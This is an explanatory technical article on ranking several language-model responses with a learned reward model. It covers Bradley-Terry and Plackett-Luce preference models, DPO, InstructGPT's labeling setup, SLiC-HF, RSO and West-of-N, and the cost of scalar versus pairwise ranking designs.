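# Ranking Several Language-Model Responses with a Learned Reward Model Instead of Human Annotators

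## Preference rankings, reward models and policies

A language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict existing text. After this stage, it may answer a question well, badly or not at all, so developers train it further to make good answers more likely. This further training often uses preferences, which are judgments that one answer is better than another.

In early systems, people read the answers and judged which were better. This is slow, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on existing human judgments and use its scores instead of collecting new judgments. A reward model can score any number of answers to the same question. Sorting the answers by score gives a ranking that can be used to train the language model.

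The prompt is the text a user submits, and the response is the model's answer. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that picks an action. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a function that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Sampling several times from that distribution therefore usually gives different responses to the same prompt.

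Take the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old, in two sentences, why bread dough rises." Four draws might produce the following:

- Response A: two plain sentences about yeast feeding on sugar and giving off gas, which the dough traps in bubbles.
- Response B: a correct account that runs to five sentences and leaves the word "fermentation" unexplained.
- Response C: two sentences with a false explanation, namely that flour swells in a warm kitchen.
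- Response D: a recipe for white bread.

Four responses to the same prompt, A, B, C and D, form a response list, and K is the number of responses in the list. A ranking orders them from best to worst, so a person who reads all four might rank them A, B, C, D. Another reader might think B and C are equally poor and give a ranking with a tie. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt with the better one marked. The ranking A, B, C, D contains six preference pairs (A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D). A comparison, ranking or rating is called a human label if it comes from a person and a reward-model label if it comes from a reward model.

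### From scores to probabilities

People who read the same responses often disagree about them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their trained labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The standard mathematics therefore assigns a probability to each possible judgment.

For pairs, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response $a$ has a score $r(a)$, and the chance that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

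$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If the bread responses score 2 for A, 1 for B, 0.5 for C and −1 for D, then A beats B with probability 73%, B beats C with probability 62%, and A beats D with probability 95%. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same formula on a different scale. The formula is a simplification because it reduces accuracy, length, tone and everything else a reader might care about to one number per response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls it a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

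The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best response from the full list, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and goes on until the list is empty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as sequential elimination from a shrinking pool. At each step the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. For a ranking with $y_1$ at the top and $y_K$ at the bottom, the probability is the product of the separate choices:

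$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

With the scores above, A comes first with probability 61%. Once A is removed, B is chosen next with probability 57%, and then C beats D with probability 82%. The last step is certain, because only D remains. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 29% for the exact order A, B, C, D. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a judge who ordered them at random would produce this one about 4% of the time.

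When K = 2 the two models are the same. The second factor in the product is 1, and the first is

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sigma(r(a)-r(b))$$

after dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(a)}$. The connection also holds inside longer lists: under Plackett-Luce, the chance that one response ranks above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same two scores, whatever else is in the list. So scores that a developer has learned from pairs can also order four responses, or forty. Plackett-Luce has rivals. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) mentions the Mallows family, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it departs from some central order. And the formula above has no place for ties.

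Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt leaves the probabilities in both models unchanged. In Bradley-Terry, the constant drops out of the difference. In Plackett-Luce, adding $c$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. If the bread responses scored 102, 101, 100.5 and 99, every probability above would be the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version, in which the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore do not fix a common zero point across prompts, so a score of 2 for a bread answer and 1 for a poem does not show that the bread answer is better. Ranking several responses to a single prompt avoids this problem because it uses only the order and the gaps within one list.

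### Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers replace that layer with a small one that outputs a single number. In the common design that Lambert describes, the input is the prompt followed by the complete response, and the new layer computes this number from the internal state at the final token.

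Before training, the number means nothing. To give it meaning, developers adjust the network until its scores make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give 0.69, and a preferred response that scores 2 points lower gives 2.13. Training therefore works hardest on the pairs that the network orders wrongly, and has little effect on pairs that it already separates widely.

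Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's preferences. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the comparisons of four groups at a time, and tested them on labelers from both the training groups and the group left out. The models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labelers whose other comparisons they had been trained on, and 69.6% of the preferences of labelers in the group left out. The first figure is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another, so there was little visible room for improvement for this pool of people. However, testing on labelers from the same contractors is fairly mild, and gives little evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of people with quite different tastes.

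With a reward model in hand, one way to train the policy is reinforcement learning: the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, works on preference pairs directly and needs no separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

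Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy from before this stage, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. Reducing the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the adjustments are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

This is the reward-model loss with a different score in it. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning here, which is to maximize reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They show that the best policy for any reward function $r$ satisfies

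$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and would take far too much computation. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is a constant that cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. This leaves the score $s$ from the DPO loss (the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms), which developers can compute from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response. $Z(x)$ also cancels at every step of the Plackett-Luce product, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, so a version of DPO can train on a full ranking at once.

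### Why people ranked whole lists

All the losses above except the last need only pairs, but people were already ranking longer lists to save labor before any list-based version of DPO existed. The best-known case is InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them 4 to 9 responses per prompt "to speed up comparison collection".

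A labeler first rated each response separately on a scale from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained harmful advice. On a second screen, the labeler then ranked all the responses from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties where two responses seemed about equally good, and later dropped the tied pairs from the reward model's training data.

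A ranking of K responses without ties contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, since each response can be paired with K−1 others and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. To collect those 36 pairs one at a time, labelers would have to read the prompt 36 times and 72 responses, counting repeats. Ranking all nine together requires reading the prompt and each response once, though the labeler will probably look back at some responses while sorting. Liu and colleagues also give this reason for collecting rankings, noting that the effort of reading the prompt is spread over many comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model had 33,207 training prompts, which at 4 to 9 responses each would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed.

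Those pairs provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In the bread example, a reader who puts A over B, B over C and C over D has settled the other three pairs, if the judgments are consistent. Each response also appears in K−1 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, treating them as independent, and found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the training examples at the expense of its accuracy on new ones. Their explanation was that a response in a list of nine could contribute to eight separate updates during that pass, and the network was already prone to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

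Their remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single element of a batch, the group of examples that training processes in one step. The loss for a prompt is then the average over its pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\binom{K}{2}$ is another way of writing K(K−1)/2. All the comparisons for a prompt now feed one update, and the overfitting went away, with much better accuracy on held-out data. The averaging also prevents a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four, a point that Lambert stresses. And it saves computation, because the network has to process each response only once: nine passes for a list of nine, with all 36 score differences then available by subtraction. A batch of 64 prompts could hold as many as 2,304 comparisons.

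Even with this grouping, the loss treats a ranking as a set of separate pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a robotics paper, describes this as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking. The effect is small in the bread example, where the six Bradley-Terry probabilities multiply to about 26%, compared with 29% for the same order under Plackett-Luce. The product is lower because independent comparisons leave some probability for circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

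It is less clear how much this matters for a reward model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting pairs and fitting the whole ranking both converge on the true scores as data accumulates, and that fitting the whole ranking uses a large dataset more efficiently. The proof assumes that human rankings follow Plackett-Luce exactly and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, whereas InstructGPT's developers trained the entire network. The result is a reason to try a full-ranking loss, and Starling's developers did use one, but it does not show that InstructGPT lost much by using pairs.

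List-based methods raise a more practical difficulty in training the policy, because every prompt needs its own ranking. Each training example consists of a prompt, a list of K responses and a label for each response, and a person must read all K responses to rank them. Ranking them together saves rereading the prompt but does not reduce the number of responses. At 4 to 9 responses per prompt, InstructGPT's labelers had between 133,000 and 299,000 responses to read. Their rankings were used to train the reward model, while the policy learned from a separate set of prompts without human labels. Lists of eight for 100,000 prompts would require reading 800,000 responses. The policy also produces different responses after training changes it, and human rankings of those would require more reading.

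## Feedback that trains the reward model and feedback that trains the policy

Training with a reward model uses two sets of labels. People provide the first set, which trains the reward model. The reward model then produces the second set, which trains the policy. The two sets usually cover different responses and often different prompts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues assembled a separate set of prompts for each stage of training.

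Labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The rankings that trained the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the policy answered a further 31,000 prompts, which all came from users of OpenAI's API (the service through which outsiders run its models) and had no human labels. It trained on its answers with a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using the reward model's scores.

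The reward model, rather than a labeler, scored those answers, so human preferences reached the policy at this stage only through that model. It had 6 billion parameters and scored policies of up to 175 billion. In later tests, labelers still preferred the resulting policies to ones that had only imitated example answers. The rankings used to train the reward model mostly covered responses from policies trained by imitation, but a little of the data came from policies already trained with PPO. Developers can repeat the cycle by having people rank the current policy's responses, training a new reward model on those rankings, and then using it to train a new policy.

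A training method that needs rankings doesn't necessarily need humans to produce them. The DPO loss requires a preferred response and a rejected one, and its Plackett-Luce version requires a ranking of responses. Neither formula depends on who or what ranked them, so a developer can get the pair or the ranking from a reward model's scores.

### Four ways to divide the labeling

InstructGPT's arrangement is one of several. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) and *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (RSO; Liu, Zhao et al., 2023) sampled new responses, labeled them with a reward model, and then trained the policy on the labeled pairs. RRHF, a related method, applies a ranking loss to lists of responses scored by a reward model or a person. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson et al., 2024) used reward-model labels to train another reward model.

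| Arrangement | What people label | What the reward model labels | What the policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model (InstructGPT) | Lists of responses, mostly from earlier policies | Each response that the policy samples during training | Reward-model scores |
| DPO on human pairs | Preference pairs | Nothing | The same human pairs |
| Reward model labels new samples for a pairwise or listwise loss (SLiC-HF, RSO, RRHF) | Preference pairs, often of other models' responses | Pairs or lists of newly sampled responses | Reward-model pairs or rankings |
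| Reward model labels data for another reward model (West-of-N) | Preference pairs for the original reward model | The best and worst response in each list | Scores from the new reward model |

DPO on human pairs uses one dataset for both kinds of feedback. It needs no separate reward model or round of sampling, but the policy learns only from responses that people have compared.

An LLM judge can replace either source of labels. It can replace the human annotators and label the pairs that train a reward model, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Pace and colleagues treat this as the special case of their scheme with no initial preference data, because the judge works from a prompt with a few examples. The judge can also replace the reward model and label the policy's samples directly. Zhao and colleagues note that SLiC-HF runs exactly the same way on AI labels as on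 human ones. In both roles, the judge's labels come from its earlier training instead of the project's human comparisons.

### Labeling new samples for the policy

SLiC-HF shows how a fixed set of human comparisons can yield a much larger set of training pairs for the policy. The task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which included 64,000 human comparisons between summaries from several other models. Zhao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on those comparisons to predict which of two summaries is better. They then took a 770-million-parameter policy that had learned to imitate reference summaries, sampled eight summaries for each of roughly 120,000 posts, and used the larger model to compare them in a knockout tournament. A tournament of eight summaries has seven matches, and each match gives one preference pair, so the procedure could produce more than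 800,000 training pairs without new human labels.

The same paper includes a version that trains the policy directly on the 64,000 human comparisons. It won 82.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 86.2% for the version trained on labeled samples. But these win rates were measured with the ranking model that had produced the labels, which favors the policy trained on them. The direct version's summaries also kept getting longer during training, and the researchers had to use the ranking model to pick a good stopping point, even though this version otherwise does without a reward model.

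A simpler method is to keep only the best sample and train the policy to imitate it. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, with Llama 2 Chat and WebGPT as examples. In the SLiC-HF experiments it reached 65.4%, well below training on both winners and losers. Human raters who compared four summaries for each of 100 posts also preferred SLiC-HF. They chose its summary 73% of the time, the human-written reference 13%, and the summaries from the imitation policy and the starting policy 5% each. This test left out the version trained directly on human comparisons, so it does not settle whether the reward-model labels were worth the extra work.

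RSO changes which samples receive labels. Its target is the best policy from the derivation of DPO, which weights the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Liu and colleagues argue that the ideal pairs for estimating this policy would be samples from the policy itself, which nobody has yet. They approximate them by drawing 64 responses from the starting policy and keeping each one with probability

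$$P(\text{keep } y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates that remain. The procedure goes through the candidates repeatedly until it has kept eight, then pairs them up and labels each pair with the reward model.

In the bread example from the previous section, the responses scored 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. With β = 0.5, the setting used in most of the RSO experiments, the first pass always keeps A, and it keeps B with probability 14%, C with probability 5% and D with probability 0.2%. With β = 5, the probabilities for B, C and D rise to 82%, 74% and 55%, and the result is close to ordinary sampling. As β approaches zero, only the top scorers are kept, which is the rejection sampling that Lambert describes. A lower β therefore means that the developer trusts the reward model more. Of the four values tested on Reddit summaries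 (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the best results. It outperformed β = 0 even when the reward model itself did the scoring.

### Labeling data for another reward model

Pace and colleagues use an older reward model, the teacher, to label training data for a new one, the student. They sample 64 responses to a prompt, use the teacher to pick the best and the worst, and add that pair to the student's training data. This limits the teacher to easy comparisons. The method's name, West-of-N, combines "best of N" and "worst of N".

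The bread scores show why labeling only the best and worst responses helps. If a human judge follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities those scores imply, the judge will agree with the teacher's label about 80% of the time on average for a pair drawn at random from the four responses, and 95% of the time for A against D. Pace and colleagues prove more generally that if the teacher's probability is within ε of the true probability for every pair, the label on the best-and-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows without limit, which is 80% when ε is 0.1. The proof assumes that each prompt has some pair of responses that people would order with near certainty, which is plausible for a bread question and less so for a request for a poem. The condition on ε is also demanding, because it must hold even for the strange responses that turn up in a very large sample.

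In the experiments, the teacher learned from half of the human comparisons in each dataset, and the student learned from that half plus an equal number of West-of-N pairs. The student's accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose by up to about 2.3 percentage points, whereas doubling the human data typically adds about one. With N = 2, where the teacher labels any two sampled responses, the extra data made the student worse than a model trained on the human data alone. Gains were also smaller where the teacher was weak, as on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, where it matched human choices only 66.9% of the time.

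Some of the improvement may come from a difference in how the teacher and student judged responses. The teacher compared two responses side by side, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each one separately, as the student did. The student could therefore improve by learning from the teacher's more accurate judgments. The gains were smaller when the teacher also scored responses separately, which suggests that this difference explains part of the effect.

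Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a student learns from pairs of this kind. The cleanest case pairs the best of N responses with a separate random draw. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the policy's responses that the teacher scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the share it scores strictly lower. The best of N is $y$ when all N draws score at most as high as $y$ but not all of them score lower, which has probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$ if there are no ties. With unlimited data, a student trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns the reward

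$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{F(y) - F^-(y)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. When each individual response is rare, the logarithm is close to $(N-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant. A response at the 90th percentile then scores about 0.6 higher than the median response if N = 2, and about 8.8 higher if N = 16.

The teacher's scores affect this formula only through percentiles. A student trained on best-of-N pairs therefore learns how the teacher orders responses but not how far apart it scores them. Two neighboring responses can end up the same distance apart in the student's scores whether the teacher rated one far above the other or barely above it. For pairs taken from the same list, such as West-of-N's best and worst, there is no equally simple formula, but as N grows the learned reward approaches one that preserves the teacher's order.

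A larger N widens the gaps, which makes the order easier to learn from few examples. But two middling responses are then almost never paired, so the student gets little practice at telling them apart. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are easy to get. In their test with Llama-3.1-8B responses, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 pairs required half as many generated responses. For safety data, accuracy rose when they sampled low-scoring responses more often and fell sharply when they oversampled high-scoring ones.

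This advice appears to conflict with West-of-N, where N = 2 did harm, but the two studies measured different things. Pukdee and colleagues used one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, both to label the training pairs and to decide which test answers were right. Their accuracy therefore measures how well the student copies the teacher, and a mistaken label doesn't lower it if the test contains the same mistake. Pace and colleagues tested against human choices, so the teacher's mistakes on close pairs could reduce accuracy. The West-of-N result is more relevant to a developer who has a mediocre reward model and wants to predict human choices.

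### Can labels made from old human data teach anything new?

All these methods face an objection about circularity. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, state it carefully before arguing against its conclusion. It has three steps:

1. Reward-model labels depend on the human comparisons that trained the reward model and on responses sampled from the policy, which contain no human judgments.
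2. Processing data cannot add information about what people prefer.
3. So a policy trained on reward-model labels cannot be better than one trained directly on the human comparisons.

Processing data cannot add information to it, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality. For example, photocopying a completed questionnaire does not reveal anything the respondent left out.

A reward model starts as a language model, so its labels draw on what it learned from text as well as on the project's human data. In SLiC-HF and in most of the RSO experiments, an 11-billion-parameter reward model labeled data for a 770-million-parameter policy, so the labels may have reflected the larger network's greater knowledge of language. An LLM judge is a clearer case, since its labels need not draw on the project's human data at all. When the reward model and the policy start from the same network, however,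 knowledge learned from text gives a developer no reason to expect an improvement.

Swamy and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of that case the two routes end at the same policy. Suppose the available reward functions are exactly the logarithms of the available policies, and training always finds the best fit. Fitting a reward model to the human comparisons then gives some $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, and fitting a policy to the same comparisons, with the same loss, gives $\hat\pi$ itself. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied responses turns a reward into a policy by exponentiating and rescaling:

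$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat\pi(y' \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

The probabilities in the denominator add up to 1, so going through the reward model gives back what we started with. A similar result holds for DPO with a reference model.

They then tried to reproduce this equality in practice and could not. Working on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open language models, they started the policy and the reward model from the same network and gave them the same human comparisons. They trained one policy on the human pairs with DPO. For the other, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the top and bottom summaries with the same settings and number of training steps. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the policy trained on reward-model labels by about 10 to 12 points across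 the amounts of human data they tried. Another round of training with reward-model labels also improved the policy that had already trained on the human pairs, without any new human judgments.

So the objection's conclusion is false for this task, even though the theorem behind it is sound. The human comparisons already contained the information, but direct training did not extract all of it. The objection is wrong because a dataset can contain more information than a particular learner can use. There are two main explanations of how the reward model helps the learner use more of it.

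### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

One account, given briefly by Liu and colleagues in 2023, is that a network learns to compare two responses more easily than it learns to write good ones. Swamy and colleagues develop the idea and illustrate it with a maze. A network can judge a route by checking only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it has to know which way to turn at every junction. A few examples could therefore be enough for learning to judge routes but far too few for learning to produce them.

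Text has a similar structure. A reward model receives the finished bread answer and can check whether it has two sentences and mentions gas. The policy has to choose each word before the rest exists, so its probability for the next word must reflect how good all the possible continuations would be. That is a more complicated function, even if the two networks are the same size. Swamy and colleagues suggest that training on human comparisons finds a fairly simple reward function, and that the second stage then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. Direct training searches through all policies and needs more data to find a good one.

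As part of their evidence, they trained the same network on the same comparisons, once as an ordinary reward model and once as a policy whose probabilities served as scores. The ordinary reward model was better at predicting held-out human choices and at picking the best summary from a large sample. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked about as well as one of equal size, which would be surprising if judging summaries were as hard as writing them.

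The account also predicts that the advantage should vanish when writing is no harder than judging, and two experiments tested this. The first used summaries of only two words, which take hardly any planning to write. Training on reward-model labels improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires the reference, and a model that had it could simply output it. Here reward-model labels gave no improvement, while more training on the original pairs still helped slightly.

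The two-word test is less convincing than the ROUGE-L test because there are also far fewer possible two-word summaries, so the original data may have covered most of them. The ROUGE-L test is harder to explain another way, although no developer today would choose ROUGE-L as a goal. Another prediction, that direct training should catch up with unlimited human data, is still open, since the full dataset was evidently too small to show any sign of it.

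### Labels on responses that people never compared

The other explanation is that people often compared responses from other models or from an earlier policy, and the policy in training may write quite differently. For Reddit summaries, Pace and colleagues found that the policy was orders of magnitude more likely to produce the West-of-N responses than the ones in the human dataset. DPO on human pairs then adjusts the probabilities of text that the policy would seldom write, while a reward model can score the responses the policy does write.

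The RSO experiments trained the three policies in the table below with the same DPO loss but on different data. One learned from human pairs, one from labeled samples of the starting policy, and one from labeled samples that had passed RSO's filter. An LLM judge compared their outputs with reference text, and human raters chose the best of the three.

| Task, policy size and evaluator | Human pairs | Labeled samples | Labeled samples after RSO's filter |
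|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 770 million, LLM judge | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million, human raters | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| Dialogue, 770 million, LLM judge | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Dialogue, 770 million, human raters | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| Reddit summaries, 11 billion, LLM judge | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Dialogue, 11 billion, LLM judge | 52.8% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

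On dialogue, having the reward model label new samples helped a great deal, and it helped nearly as much when the policy was as large as the reward model. The larger network's extra knowledge therefore cannot explain most of the gain. On Reddit summaries, human raters chose the policy trained on human-labeled pairs twice as often as the one trained on samples labeled by the reward model, while the LLM judge rated the two almost equally. New samples with reward-model labels can evidently be worse than old samples with human labels. RSO's filter reversed the result, so the choice of samples seems to matter as much as whether they are new.

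Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage is the whole explanation. The labels on new responses come from a reward model trained only on the old ones, so they are guesses about unfamiliar text. When the researchers nearly tripled the labeled data by sampling responses to additional prompts, the win rate barely changed. Another experiment fits the coverage explanation rather well, though they designed it to test a different idea. They replaced the human data with pairs sampled from the starting policy and labeled by GPT-4o. Labeling fresh samples from the policy with a reward model gave almost no advantage over training on the pairs directly until training had changed the policy's responses.

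The two accounts are compatible, and both depend on the reward model judging unfamiliar responses accurately. It is more likely to do so when judging is easy to learn, which makes its labels on new samples more useful. But if it has learned a mistaken preference, such as favoring longer responses, its labels repeat that mistake on every new response, and a policy trained hard enough against them will exploit it (overoptimization).

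Labels from a reward model can help a policy make fuller use of the judgments people have already given, but they cannot show that people would dislike something no labeler has seen. Llama 2's developers accordingly kept collecting human comparisons of the latest policy's responses during training, and updated the reward model along with the policy. Pace and colleagues suspect that comparisons between nearly equal responses are useful when people label them but harmful when a reward model does, because the model's choices in these cases are mostly noise, while people's choices are still evidence of their taste.

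## How a reward model ranks several responses

SLiC-HF, RSO and West-of-N all start from several sampled responses to one prompt and labels from a reward model. To turn such samples into a ranking, a developer goes through five steps:

1. Take a prompt and choose the list size K.
2. Sample K responses and remove any duplicates.
3. Run the reward model to get a score for each response.
4. Sort the responses from highest score to lowest, with a rule for ties.
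5. Store the prompt, the responses, their order and their scores.

Nearly all the computation goes into sampling and scoring the responses, because sorting them takes almost none. The last step includes the scores because some training methods need them and they can't be recovered from the order alone.

### Sampling the list

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how varied the draws are. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 69%, 26% and 5%. At a temperature near zero, the sampler almost always picks the most likely token, so the K responses are nearly identical. A higher temperature gives more variety but also more nonsense. For the LiPO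 experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, drawing each token from the 40 most probable.

Short answers often repeat even at moderate temperatures. If a policy gives one particular answer 20% of the time, about half of all lists of eight samples will contain it at least twice. Two copies of a response have the same probability under the policy, so the difference between them in the DPO loss is always zero and the pair provides no training signal. Removing copies before scoring avoids these pairs and reduces the number of calls to the reward model.

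The responses can come from more than one model. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) took four responses per prompt from the public dataset UltraFeedback and added five from a fine-tuned Llama3-8B. They scored all nine with the reward model ArmoRM, then kept the two highest-scoring responses, the two lowest-scoring and a random four of the other five.

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, started with Anthropic's dialogue data, in which people had compared two responses per prompt. They generated more responses and scored them with a reward model to get lists of eight responses. Extending human data this way can produce labels that contradict the human ones. A reward model that matches the human label on 70% of pairs will reverse it on the other 30%, and the developer has to decide which label to keep.

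Lists of responses from several models tend to vary more in quality, which makes them easier to rank correctly. They also have the coverage problem described in the previous section, because the policy may rarely write responses like those from the other models.

### How many calls each design needs

The standard reward model from the first section is a scalar model, which gives each response one number. Ranking K responses takes K passes through the network. The order is always consistent, because if response A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Adding a ninth response to a ranked list of eight takes only one more pass.

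A pairwise reward model compares two responses at a time, so covering every pair among K responses takes K(K−1)/2 calls. In the LiPO experiments, the model received the prompt and two responses, marked A and B, and output "A" or "B". Liu and colleagues used the probability it gave to "A" as the estimated chance that response A was better. The model's preferred response matched the human choice for 73.2% of summary pairs and 69.8% of dialogue pairs.

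The number of comparisons doubles if the developer asks about each pair in both orders. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this may be necessary because a language model processes the two responses in sequence, so swapping them can change the result. Randomly swapping responses in the training data, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces this effect, and averaging the results from both orders removes it. For example, if response A has a 70% chance of being preferred when it comes first and a 56% chance when it comes second, the developer uses the average, 63%.

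| Design | Calls for K responses | K = 4 | K = 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | K | 4 | 8 | One score per response, always a consistent order |
| Pairwise model, each pair once | K(K−1)/2 | 6 | 28 | One win probability per pair, cycles possible |
| Pairwise model, both orders | K(K−1) | 12 | 56 | The same, without the effect of position |
| One knockout tournament | K−1 | 3 | 7 | A winner, but no full ranking |
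| Model that processes the whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 | One score per response, or an order |

Some methods use more comparisons than a single tournament but fewer than comparing all pairs. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a method that runs three tournaments with different random draws, which takes 21 comparisons for eight responses. Merge sort needs at most 17, but it assumes that the comparisons are consistent, so one wrong result can put a response several places too high or too low. Another method in *RankBuffer* compares each new response with seven fixed ones. This takes 56 comparisons for eight responses, twice as many as comparing all pairs, but the number grows in proportion to K, so the method needs fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs when the list has more than 15 responses.

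### When pairwise preferences form a cycle

A pairwise model can rate response A above B, B above C, and C above A. Such a cycle may be a mistake, but it can also accurately describe a group's preferences. Suppose one reader ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, no set of scalar scores can represent such a cycle. Any ranking of the three responses matches at most two of the three majority preferences.

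Cycles give a developer a cheap check on a pairwise model, because finding them requires no human labels. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) revives a test that the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised for human judges. It counts the circular triads, which are sets of three responses whose comparisons form a cycle. If response $i$ wins $w_i$ of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

$$d = \binom{K}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \binom{w_i}{2}$$

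With four responses, win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0 mean there are no circular triads, and counts of 2, 2, 1 and 1 mean there are two, the maximum. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of $d$, the number of circular triads, to its maximum, so a judge whose preferences contain no cycles has a coefficient of 1.

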